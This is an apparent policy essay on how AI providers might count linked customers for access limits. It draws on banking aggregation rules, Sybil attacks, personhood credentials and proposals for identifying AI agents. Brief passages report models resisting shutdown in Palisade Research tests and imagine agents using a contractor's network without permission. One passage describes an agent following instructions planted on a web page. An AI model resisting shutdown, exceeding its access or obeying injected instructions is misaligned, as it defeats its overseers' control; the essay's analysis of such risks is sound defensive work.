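Proposals that start by verifying the individual are easier on scientists without a large employer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* would accept an ORCID record for access to moderate-risk content, but that record reveals little about a person's laboratory or its security. *BioTIER* recommends both individual verification and institutional oversight, which is close to OpenAI's current arrangement.

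Institutional approval is probably weaker evidence of legitimacy for AI use than for a DNA order. Biosafety officers and committees mostly review work with organisms and biological material. A student can design a protein on a laptop without doing anything they would normally review, so a university that vouches for her may know little about how she uses the model. An AI developer that relies on the university's approval would need to ask whether anyone there supervises computational work.

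If the student later orders DNA made to her design, the supplier can check the design too. But the AI developer may have approved her laboratory head, while the supplier's customer may be the university's purchasing office or a distributor. Without a shared identifier, neither company could tell from its records that the same person designed the sequence and wants the DNA.

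## How financial regulation counts linked parties as one

Banks and financial regulators have dealt with split transactions and linked customers for decades, but they have no single definition of a customer. Each rule has its own test for whether parties are linked, because each is meant to prevent a different harm. The same two companies can therefore count as one party under the rules for cash deposits but as separate parties under the rules for wheat trading.

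| Rule | Harm it targets | What links two parties | Effect of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reporting | Criminals bank cash without leaving a record | One person makes the transactions or stands behind them | The bank files a report |
| EU and Basel limits on large exposures | Several borrowers fail together and bring down their bank | Control or economic dependence | The bank has lent too much |
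| US futures position limits | One trader builds an unduly large position | Ownership of 10 percent, control of trading, or an agreement | The trader has broken the limit |
| US shareholder disclosure | Investors secretly assemble a large stake in a company | Acting together | The investors must disclose their stake |

### Two cash deposits of $6,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A federal regulation, eCFR's *Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in one business day.

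Suppose a café owner deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon. Neither deposit needs a report by itself, but the bank must count all its domestic branches together. If it knows that she made both deposits, it has to report $12,000. Small changes to the example can give a different answer:

- If she makes one deposit on Saturday and the other on Monday, the bank still adds them, because a weekend deposit counts as Monday's.
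- If she makes them on Monday and Tuesday, it doesn't.
- If she deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day, there is no report, because the bank totals cash in and cash out separately.
- If she uses two banks, each normally knows about only $6,000.

The words "by or on behalf of" cover both the person who deposits the cash and the party it belongs to. *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), from the Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 into a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 into an employer's account. The bank must report $11,000 if it knows that the same person made both deposits, even though the money belongs to two parties.

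FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if the same person owns all of them. A bank can drop that presumption if the businesses share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays another's bills. In one FinCEN example, two companies have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds. If one deposits $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank should report the deposits together.

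The bank makes this judgement from what it learns in the ordinary course of business. FinCEN offers no universal formula, so two banks could reach different conclusions about the same pair of companies. That is tolerable because a mistaken link usually leads only to an unnecessary report, and the customer can still deposit the money.

### The offence of splitting transactions

The café owner may have a good reason for using two banks, such as having a shop near each. But if she splits the cash to avoid a report, she commits a separate offence called structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers transactions with "one or more" financial institutions, so using two banks doesn't protect her. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if she breaks another federal law at the same time or if the splitting is part of a pattern of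 illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

This offence partly makes up for the limits of the counting rule. The customer can be guilty even if neither bank knows the total, but a prosecutor has to prove that she divided the money to avoid a report. Two deposits of $6,000 are weak evidence of that purpose. Forty deposits of $9,500 would be much stronger evidence, especially if she had asked a cashier what the reporting threshold was.

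FinCEN has lowered the cash reporting threshold where it thinks the usual one misses too much. From September 2026 to March 2027, certain businesses near the Mexican border that change or transfer money must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. FinCEN also encourages them to report customers who seem to be staying below $1,000, so it evidently expects some people to split their cash into smaller amounts. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel in September that the government intended to relax the reporting requirements for banks, according to Hill (2026), *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*.

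### Borrowers that could fail together

Lending limits protect the bank itself. EU law and the standards of the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, generally cap a bank's exposure to one client or group of connected clients at 25 percent of its Tier 1 capital, the core funds that absorb losses. A bank with €1 billion in Tier 1 capital could lend a group up to €250 million.

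The first connection is control. The Basel rules treat a company that holds more than half of another's votes as controlling it, though a bank can also find control on other grounds. EU law lets the bank show that companies under common control don't form a single risk.

The second kind of connection is economic dependence, which can exist without common ownership. Suppose the bank lends €150 million to a carmaker and €130 million to a parts supplier that sells the carmaker 80 percent of its output. If the carmaker collapsed, the supplier probably couldn't repay its loan. The bank therefore has to add the two loans together, and the €280 million total is over the limit. Under the Basel rules, one sign of this dependence is that a client gets at least half of its receipts from another client.

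Finding economic dependence takes work, so Basel requires banks to look for it only when their exposure to a single client exceeds 5 percent of Tier 1 capital, which for this bank would be €50 million. A bakery with a €200,000 loan may depend just as heavily on one hotel, but the bakery's failure wouldn't threaten the bank.

The supplier may never have discussed borrowing with the carmaker, and neither has done anything wrong. Adding their loans together makes sense only because the harm comes from both failing at once.

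### Futures traders with a common owner

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits speculative positions in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. To keep traders from escaping the limit by dividing a position among several companies, the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) generally requires a person to add together all positions whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10 percent. They must also add the positions of anyone with whom they trade under an express or implied agreement.

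Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts and an investor owns 10 percent of three grain traders, each holding 400. Unless an exemption applies, the investor has to count all 1,200 contracts, not just 10 percent of them (120). If the investor owned 9 percent of each company, didn't control their trading and had no trading agreement with them, it would normally count none of the contracts.

The CFTC explains that a stake below 10 percent in an account that somebody else manages generally doesn't give the holder control over trading or a way to build a large position through several accounts. Investors had argued that even larger stakes could be passive. The CFTC allowed owners to count their positions separately from those of companies that trade independently, but it didn't exempt every passive investment.

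The CFTC first proposed a stricter exemption from adding positions together for majority owners, who would have had to apply individually, with no deadline for the agency to decide. Under the final rule, any owner with a stake of 10 percent or more can use the exemption if the companies meet its conditions. According to the law firm Cadwalader (2016), the change makes common control of trading the main reason for adding positions together.

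To qualify, the owner and the company must not know about each other's trading decisions. They must have written procedures that keep their trading data apart and separately developed trading systems, and they can't share employees who control trading. Their risk management systems must not reveal either side's trades or strategy to the other. These conditions are much more demanding than separate incorporation, but a wholly owned subsidiary can meet them.

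The owner also has to notify the CFTC, with a senior officer's certificate that the conditions are met. According to a 2017 CFTC staff letter, a late notice doesn't put the owner in breach if it arrives within five business days of when the owner knew, or should have known, that the notice was missing. A separate provision makes investors add together accounts that use substantially identical trading strategies. Otherwise someone could avoid having their stakes counted together by putting money into many funds that made the same trades and keeping each stake below 10 percent.

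Even this long-established system has been hard to apply. CFTC staff have repeatedly promised not to recommend enforcement of some notice and aggregation duties, including duties that concern owned companies, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements*. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome relief CFTC staff extends no action relief on position aggregation requirements* (2025) explains that the 2025 extension lasts until a future rule on the subject takes effect.

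### Investors who act together

The fourth test can link parties who have no owner in common. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, investors who act as a group to acquire, hold or sell a company's shares count as one person. A person with more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares generally must disclose the holding. If four funds each own 2 percent and agree to buy more shares together so they can replace the board, they form a group with 8 percent and must disclose it. Other shareholders can then see that someone may be trying to take control.

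In 2023 guidance, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote that investors can form a group without an express agreement, but that merely exchanging views about a company doesn't normally make them one. Four funds that each own 2 percent of a company aren't a group just because they all dislike its chief executive. But if a large investor tells others that it is about to disclose a stake, to get them to buy before the price rises, and they do buy, the investor and those buyers may have become a group.

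Such cases can be hard to decide. In 2008 a federal judge found that two hedge funds had formed a group over shares in the railway company CSX, relying on circumstantial evidence such as the pattern of their meetings and trades. In 2011 an appeals court sent the question back for more precise findings about what the funds had agreed to do. The judge had sworn testimony and the funds' emails, evidence that an AI developer investigating two customers would rarely have.

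### Owners of 25 percent or more

Applying any of these tests to a company requires knowing who is behind it, so US banks must identify the beneficial owners of most corporate customers. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* covers every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. At most four people can each own that much, so a bank has to identify no more than five people.

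The usual international threshold is about the same. It keeps the check manageable but wasn't designed to find every link. Someone who owns 24 percent of each of ten companies would be missing from all ten forms unless they also ran one of the companies. If the same manager ran all ten, the bank would have a useful lead, though the manager might be a hired professional who didn't know what the investor was doing elsewhere.

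The bank verifies that the people on the form exist, but it may accept the customer's word that they are the owners unless it knows something that casts doubt on that claim. The real owner of a shell company (one with no real business) could therefore name a cousin with a genuine passport as the owner and pass the check. Banks don't have to identify the owners of many listed companies and regulated financial firms, and for non-profits they have to identify only the person in charge.

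FinCEN has also reduced how often banks must repeat the ownership check. Under an order that the SBA Office of Advocacy dates to 13 February 2026, a bank must identify owners when a company opens its first account there, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it. Opening another account no longer triggers a check automatically. This saves honest companies from filling in the same form again, but a bank may take longer to notice that a company has new owners.

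The federal ownership register has shrunk far more. In August, the Treasury made the 2025 exemption for American companies permanent, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. Land Line's *BOI reporting* cites figures from a lawsuit that put the number of companies that must report at under 30,000, down from over 32 million. According to the suit, a foreign company can avoid reporting by creating an American subsidiary.

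Twenty states and the District of Columbia brought that suit on 27 October. They want a court to overturn the exemptions and block the Treasury's plan to delete earlier reports by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. Two county prosecutors have brought a similar case. They argue in CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* that without the roughly 15 million reports, investigators must subpoena one bank after another to find out who owns a shell company. The Treasury replies that the requirement burdened law-abiding small businesses and that collecting the information indiscriminately wouldn't give investigators highly valuable evidence.

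National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* reports that the underlying law remains in force and that the government has acknowledged a future administration could withdraw the exemptions. AI developers lose little directly, because they never had general access to the register, but they do lose the possibility that an agency could use it to check a suspected link for them.

### When researchers asked for anonymous companies

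A rule about owners works only if the firms that apply it ask who the owners are. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for other people do ask. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking for a company and stressing that they wanted confidentiality.

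The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some came from supposed customers in countries with little corruption. Others carried obvious warning signs, such as a customer who worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country, or one from a country that people associated with terrorism who worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned the international identification standards, and some offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers recorded whether each firm replied and which documents it asked for.

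The firms didn't ask for proper identification in 48 percent of their replies, and in 22 percent they didn't ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. On average, a customer would have needed to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an offer of an untraceable company, but only about eight in rich countries.

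Firms were only slightly more careful with customers who looked corrupt. Mentioning the standards didn't make firms more likely to follow them, and an offer of extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. The researchers didn't buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for identification later. Many others never replied, and a firm that ignored a suspicious email may have been turning the customer down.

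The emails are now about 15 years old, and many countries have since tightened their rules, so these percentages aren't estimates of what would happen today. In a later experiment, *Banking Bad?*, the same three researchers used shell companies with different risk profiles to ask banks for accounts. They found little sign that banks treated the riskier applicants more strictly. Developers that rely on intermediaries to check customers could run similar tests with invented applicants, and would learn more from them than from reading the intermediaries' written policies.

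### How far the tests suit AI access

Cash limits work because dollars add up. Two deposits of $6,000 are worth as much as one of $12,000. Dangerous help from a model has no common unit like the dollar. One requester could ask 12,000 harmless questions and learn nothing dangerous, while another might need only two answers to learn something dangerous. A developer could give each request a risk score and add up the scores, but the total wouldn't reflect that two halves of one working exploit are more dangerous than halves of two different ones.

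The cash rule therefore suits distillation best, because a competitor needs a great many of Claude's outputs to train on. For a single exploit or a biological protocol, the developer can tell little from the number of requests. It has to read the linked accounts' requests together and judge what they add up to, which takes more work and exposes more of the customer's private material.

The phrase "by or on behalf of" would improve most AI access rules. It covers an employee who uses two accounts and a laboratory that sends requests through other people's accounts. A developer would still need to find out whom a reseller was serving, and banks have the same difficulty with customers who handle other people's money.

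The exemption for independent traders offers a way to avoid merge errors within a corporate group. Two subsidiaries could show that they have separate security teams and that neither can see the other's outputs. The security firm that shared a drive with its sister company would rightly fail this test. But futures exchanges and regulators can check positions against trading records, while an AI developer usually can't see whether a recipient passed an answer to another company. For the most dangerous capabilities, an officer's certificate probably isn't enough without some kind of audit.

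Economic dependence is a poor test for whether AI customers count as one actor. A start-up that gets all its revenue from one client isn't responsible for what that client does, and banning both for the client's conduct would be a merge error. The dependence might still justify asking whether the start-up will hand its outputs to the client. The test for investors who act together better suits cooperating parties with no common owner. As in securities law, the developer would have to distinguish an agreement from similar behaviour, since hundreds of strangers can use the same public prompt.

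AI companies also lack much of the legal system that supports these rules. American banks have to report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, and the law protects them from civil claims when they do. Registered banks can also share information about suspected money laundering with each other under legal protection, so the café owner's two banks could tell each other what they had seen. AI developers mostly have no equivalent duty to report suspicious customers and no dedicated channel for reporting them. Some laws require developers to report serious safety incidents, but a customer who sends worrying requests to two companies may not cause such an incident.

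A developer can at least forbid customers to split their use to avoid its limits. It could then act on evidence of deliberate splitting without first deciding that all the accounts belonged to one actor. But it could usually respond only by closing the accounts or suing, and it couldn't compel another AI company to produce its records.

### Closed accounts and excluded customers

These financial rules also harm people who have done nothing wrong. US tax investigators used to seize money when a pattern of deposits looked like structuring, which means splitting money into small deposits to avoid a report. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these cases and found that 91 percent involved money from legal sources. Structuring is an offence even when the money is legal, so some owners had broken the law, but others had ordinary business reasons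 for small deposits. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

Banks can also protect themselves by dropping whole categories of customers. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, a community bank that handled much of the remaining money-transfer business between the United States and Somalia, closed the transfer companies' accounts. Families who depended on money from relatives had not caused whatever risk the bank saw. An AI developer could similarly cut off all independent security researchers or small foreign laboratories if checking them cost more than they paid.

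Banks in Britain closed more than 343,000 accounts in the year to 2022, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. The figures don't show how many closures were mistakes. Customers often can't find out whether theirs was, because a bank that has reported a suspicion may be committing an offence if it tells them.

For contracts agreed since late April 2026, British banks generally have to give customers 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. An AI developer couldn't reasonably let a customer keep a dangerous capability for three months while the two argued about whether the customer was linked to another party. It could suspend the restricted tier at once, leave the ordinary model available, and tell the customer which link it believed it had found.

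## Proposals for one credential per person and for identifying AI agents

Every identity check described so far relies on an institution that vouches for the customer, such as a passport office, an employer or a company register. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argues that without a trusted authority to issue identities, one party can always present itself as many, except under conditions that no large online system could realistically meet.

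### Why open sign-up invites false identities

Douceur imagines computers that know one another only through messages. Public-key cryptography prevents impersonation by letting each computer create an identity that nobody else can forge, but a computer can create a thousand such identities almost as easily as one. Douceur otherwise makes the defenders' task easier by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can block the network.

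One defence is to test newcomers with a task that uses up most of a computer's resources. Suppose the task is a puzzle that takes the weakest honest computer a minute. An attacker with 50 times the computing power can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass as 50 participants. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise even the weakest computer can pass under one name at 9:00, under another at 9:01, and so on.

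Existing participants could instead vouch for newcomers. If each newcomer needs ten participants to vouch for them, an attacker who gets ten false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If 100 honest participants test newcomers at different times, a weak attacker can present a different identity to each of ten groups of ten, and all ten identities will have enough participants vouching for them.

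To work without an authority, a system would need participants with nearly equal resources, and they would all have to run their tests at the same time. It would also have to require more participants to vouch for each newcomer than there are faulty participants in the whole system. An AI provider with open sign-up can't meet the first two conditions, because its customers join throughout the year and range from students to companies with their own data centres. A monthly fee works better than a one-off puzzle, since an operator has to keep paying for every account. But a student may not be able to afford a fee that is trivial for a laboratory.

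Many providers implicitly rely on authorities, such as phone companies. A phone number is evidence of a separate customer only if phone companies make it hard to get many numbers. Douceur warns that such evidence can lose its value when someone changes the system behind it. His example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses. A proposed privacy feature would have made those addresses easier to change. Virtual phone numbers and virtual payment cards have since weakened two common sign-up checks in a similar way.

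An authority doesn't guarantee one identity per person either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring this, and that in practice someone has to check people manually or in person. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### One credential for each person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential proving that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. The issuer could be a government, a company or a non-profit, and it wouldn't be able to track what people do with their credentials. Before issuing one, it might check a tax number, a passport or a scan of the person's iris. Staff of OpenAI and Microsoft co-wrote the paper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, which uses iris scans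 for a similar purpose, though the paper doesn't endorse any particular system.

In one version, a new holder creates a pair of linked keys. The holder keeps one secret, and the issuer puts the other on a public list. To use the credential, the holder sends a provider a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they have the secret key for some entry on the list without revealing which entry. The provider learns that the holder is a real person, but not who they are.

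The provider also needs to recognise that person next time. The holder's device therefore combines the secret key *s* with the provider's name to make a pseudonym. For providers A and B, the pseudonyms are

*p*_A = *f*(*s*, A) and *p*_B = *f*(*s*, B).

The function *f* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can work backwards from the result to the key.

Suppose Maria's pseudonym is 7Q4 at provider A and K92 at provider B. If she tries to open a second account at A, her device produces 7Q4 again, so A can refuse the account or count the use of both accounts together. Even if A, B and the issuer pool their records, they can't tell from the pseudonyms that 7Q4 and K92 belong to the same person.

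If each provider allows 1,000 sensitive requests a month, Maria can send only 1,000 to A, however many accounts she tries to open there. But she can send another 1,000 to B, because neither provider can see how many requests she has sent to the other. With ten providers, she could send 10,000.

The limit at a single provider also depends on how many issuers it accepts. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution can shut a person out. If A accepts three, Maria could get a credential from each and open three accounts, which raises her limit at A to 3,000. Adler and colleagues accept this because a person with three accounts can do much less harm than one with a hundred. A could reduce the number of duplicate accounts by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each issue credentials only to their own residents.

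Personhood credentials are mainly useful for counting, since they reveal nothing about a person's job or purpose. Only human beings can hold them, so 20 employees working on one project can have 20 valid credentials while their employer has none. A provider that treated each credential as a separate actor would make a split error, even though nobody had lied.

The privacy protection covers only the credential. If Maria pays A and B with the same card, they can use it to link her accounts. Providers could also link accounts by their behaviour, as Anthropic did in the distillation cases.

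### A pseudonym that two providers share

A and B could enforce their limits jointly by agreeing on a common label. Maria's device would then compute *f*(*s*, AB) for both companies and give each the same pseudonym. The companies could limit her to 1,000 requests in total, and B could refuse her after A had banned her. They could also link her requests if she asked A for one half of a dangerous exploit and B for the other.

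The drawback is that A and B could also link everything else Maria does with them. She may ask A about an illness and use B for her employer's code. If B knows her legal name from an invoice, A can learn whose medical questions it has been answering. A mistaken ban would also follow her from one company to the other, much as a mistake in shared DNA screening records could follow an honest customer between suppliers.

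The two companies could limit the damage by using the shared pseudonym only for restricted cybersecurity or biology tiers and changing it each month. Maria's ordinary questions would then stay separate, and the companies couldn't use the pseudonyms to connect her activity in May with that in June. However, they also couldn't enforce a ban beyond the end of the month.

Another design would borrow from electronic cash. Adler and colleagues note that their pseudonyms resemble the codes that stop people from spending a digital coin twice. Each person could receive 1,000 anonymous single-use tokens a month and use one for every sensitive request. All providers would check a shared list of used tokens. This would limit each person's total sensitive requests across providers without letting the companies see which tokens came from the same person.

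| Design | Limit at one provider | Limit across providers | Can a ban follow the person? | Can providers combine a person's requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pseudonyms | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared pseudonym | Yes | Yes, if they share counts | Yes | Yes |
| Separate pseudonyms and single-use tokens | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Like the cash-reporting rule, the tokens would suit distillation better than an exploit split into two requests.

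### Credentials that people lend, sell or lose

If Anthropic had required a credential from a single issuer and allowed one account per credential, the operators of the 24,000 accounts in its February report would have needed credentials from 24,000 people. With three accepted issuers, 8,000 people would have been enough, because each could have supplied three credentials. Getting credentials from that many people is much harder than making up names, but a well-funded operator could try to buy them.

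Adler and colleagues expect that limiting each person to one credential per issuer will make credentials scarce and expensive, since people will hesitate to sell something they need themselves. This argument gets stronger as more services require the credential. In the early years, many people might have little use for theirs and sell it cheaply.

Lending is harder to detect. If a provider checks the credential only at sign-up, someone can verify an account and hand it over. Adler and colleagues worry about "authentication farms", where people verify accounts in bulk for bots to use. A provider can ask for the credential more often, but that also inconveniences honest users. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly or periodically check that the original holder still has them.

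Replacing a lost credential involves a trade-off with privacy. If Maria loses her phone, the issuer has to cancel her old credential before giving her a new one, so it needs some record connecting her to the old one. An issuer that keeps no such record could make credentials expire quickly and ask her to wait until hers does. In the design above, a replacement with a new secret key would also give her new pseudonyms. Somebody banned by A could report a loss and return under a new pseudonym, unless the issuer found a private way to carry the old ones over.

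The issuer can also make mistakes or cheat. It might create credentials for people who don't exist, which is one reason Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits. A system based only on passports and identity cards would also shut out the about 850 million people who have no official identity document. An issuer could ask acquaintances to vouch for them instead, but a person with several separate social circles might then get several credentials.

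### Professional certificates

A provider deciding who may use a biology tier usually needs to know more than that the applicant is a separate person. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes tying credentials to categories of content. In one example, anyone could get basic information about pathogens, users who passed an identity check could get protocols for CRISPR gene editing, and users with a biosafety certificate could get information about the surface proteins of viruses.

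The provider would classify each answer as the model produced it and, by default, refuse sensitive answers to users without the right credential. If the classifier was unsure, the provider could allow the answer but log it for review. This should make it harder for someone without the credential to get harmful information by splitting a question into innocent-looking parts, because each part could require a credential. A certified scientist could still ask all the parts, since the scheme has no rule for assessing one person's requests together.

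A biosafety certificate is good evidence that an authority has judged somebody able to handle dangerous material. It is weaker evidence of their intentions, and it may not show whether they still work in a laboratory. An ORCID researcher record proves less, because anyone with an email address can register and a person can fairly easily get two identifiers.

Certificates with a unique number would help a provider notice that the same person had opened two accounts. Two providers that recorded the number could also link that person's accounts across their services, so the number would in effect be a shared pseudonym attached to a real name. The paper accepts that linking people to their requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse usage without exposing individual conversations.

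It also acknowledges that some countries don't issue the necessary certificates, so providers might have to approve some researchers manually. Nobody has tested the proposed classifiers on these risk categories. Some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that legitimate researchers need, which would make the categories hard to define.

The argument for trying the scheme is strongest where a provider already refuses requests. If it asks for credentials only in those cases, honest users lose nothing and some gain access. Safety then depends on whether the credentials keep out most dangerous applicants. Extending the checks to answers that people can get freely today would burden users. The paper estimates that a check on every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5 percent that an existing safety filter wrongly refuses. But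 the burden would be uneven, since a virologist might need the credential for much of her working day.

### How many agents are there?

Credentials and certificates identify people, but an AI agent may be sending the requests. An agent is a model that carries out a task with little supervision, often by using other software or starting copies of itself. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets a Claude agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7, and sends out small open-source Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them.

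Three months later, the FBI arrives because one or more of these agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

The Claude agent and its copies could count as one actor because they started out identical, or as 18 because each has its own task and memory. An investigator could also group agents by the company that made the model, or by the goal they share. Grouping by goal is difficult because nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its internal numbers, and two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals. It is also hard to say whether a long-running agent remains the same actor, since its developer may update the model and its user may change the instructions until little of the original remains.

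Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an agent's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts agents into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. They argue that the law will need both, because the owner of a capable agent can't foresee or supervise everything it does. By comparison, when a shop assistant attacks a customer, the law can punish the assistant as well as the shop.

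They explain the need for thick identification with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for Betty's crimes and Betty doesn't care, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one won't deter them. The law would have to treat the twins as two actors in the first case and as one in the second. With AI agents, it would have to make that choice without knowing their goals.

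Evidence of how models treat their own copies is slight. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Those models may have taken the survival of other copies into account, or they may have been responding to the more dramatic wording.

### A company for agents to run

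Arbel and colleagues propose avoiding the counting problem by creating a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and its owners would normally risk only what they had invested.

The system would work as follows:

1. The owner registers the A-corp and gives a managing agent its main digital key.
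2. The manager issues limited keys to other agents. One might be able to inspect network settings, while another might be able to spend up to $100.
3. An agent signs each action with its key. A bank or seller checks the signature against a national registry, which can also list what that key allows.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the key back to the A-corp and its human owners. A seller wouldn't ordinarily see the owners' names, just as a shop doesn't need a cardholder's bank records.

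The law would treat every action signed with an A-corp's key as the A-corp's own, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether 18 copies of Claude were one agent or 18. Arbel and colleagues think registration should eventually be compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, and that businesses should have to check that agents are registered. Otherwise agents could stay anonymous whenever both sides of a transaction preferred it.

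Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve the thick problem gradually. An A-corp's managers need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that share control with the wrong agents should waste their resources and disappear. This prediction relies on market discipline, which would come too late if a badly run A-corp caused a disaster first. Arbel and colleagues list single catastrophic acts and criminals who switch identities among the objections to their plan.

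For an AI provider, an A-corp would be a stable customer with a known owner. But someone with 20 A-corps could get 20 allowances unless the provider counted them as one customer. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this. That may be true for ordinary business, but it is less convincing when a second allowance is worth more than that cost. The registry would at least show which A-corps had the same declared owner, though that owner could be a front.

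### Counting the agent as the person or company behind it

Many legal scholars would treat the human or company behind an AI agent as the actor. Arbel and colleagues cite Jack Balkin's view that the main question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause benefits or injuries. On this view, an agent needs no separate legal standing, because its actions are attributed to its principal, the person or company it acts for.

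Counting agents' requests toward the person or firm running them seems the better starting point for access tiers. Suppose a security firm's 12 penetration testers each run five agents, and the provider allows 1,000 sensitive requests per actor. The firm can send 60,000 requests if each agent counts as an actor, 12,000 if each tester does, and 1,000 if the whole firm counts as one. A customer can start another agent in seconds, so a limit on each agent would hardly restrict anyone. The provider may need to give the firm a larger allowance, but it should base that allowance on the firm's work rather than on how many agents the firm has started.

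Counting agents as their principal works less well for punishment than for limits. If a stranger plants instructions on a web page and one of a firm's agents follows them, banning the whole firm would be a merge error. The provider could instead suspend that agent's key while the firm investigates, and still count the agent's requests towards the firm's total. It therefore makes sense to give each agent its own identifier, even if limits apply to the principal.

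Personhood credentials could also link an agent to its principal without revealing the principal's name. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could carry proof that a real person stands behind it. A marketplace could then detect that ten apparently independent bidders belonged to the same person, and suspend that person if the agents broke its rules. But a victim can't sue someone known only by a pseudonym, and the credential doesn't cover an agent that works for a company rather than an individual.

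### Standards for delegation

Engineers can already record some of these relationships with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act for a person on another service without getting their password. A 2020 extension from the Internet Engineering Task Force lets an access token name both the person and the program acting for them. If one agent passes the work to another, the token can list both. The service bases its decision on the person and the current agent, with earlier agents listed only for information. An AI provider could therefore count the requests against the person who started the chain.

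But two providers may know that person by different names. OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in to one service through another, has an option that gives each service a different identifier for the same user. This protects privacy, but as with Maria's two pseudonyms, the providers can't tell from these identifiers that they have the same user.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how organisations could use existing identity standards to recognise agents, control what they may do and record whom they act for. Using them this way would help with tracing and narrow suspensions. A provider would still need its own rule for corporate groups, because a token that correctly names a subsidiary doesn't determine whether the subsidiary's requests count towards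 the parent company's limit.

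## How the definitions treat the same seven applicants

The table compares the eight cases. "None published" means only that a company has no public rule, though it may have unpublished ones.

| Case | Unit judged | Linking test | Evidence | Quantity summed | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak | A verified individual, or the company named in the application | None published for separate customers | Identity document and hardware key, or a business check | None published | None published | Refusal, or suspension of the person or company |
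| Anthropic's ownership rule | A company and its owners | Ownership above 50 percent, or control | Ownership records | Owners' stakes, not their use | Current ownership | No access to Claude |
| June 2026 order | Each person, then each listed organisation and its employees | Nationality and immigration status, then employment | Proof of status, then the government's list | Nothing | 12 to 30 June | No access to two models without a licence |
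| Distillation campaigns | The laboratory or reseller behind the accounts | Matching payments, networks, timing, content or metadata | Anthropic's records and partners' reports | Exchanges with Claude | Length of the campaign | Account bans |
| Chip purchase caps (withdrawn) | The ultimate parent | The same ultimate parent | The buyer's certificate | Processing performance | A calendar year | A licence requirement |
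| DNA screening | The person or institution that orders | None shared by suppliers | The institution's confirmation and the supplier's records | Nothing across suppliers | None for orders; US suppliers will keep records for eight years | Refusal, a report to the authorities or lost funding |
| Financial rules | A person, company or group, depending on the rule | Acting for someone, ownership, control, dependence or agreement | Bank and trading records, owners' statements | Cash, loans, contracts or shares | One business day for cash, the current total for the rest | A report, a disclosure or a broken limit |
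| Personhood credentials (proposed) | One human being | The same pseudonym at one provider | A credential from an accepted issuer | Accounts or requests | Set by the provider | One account, or one shared limit |

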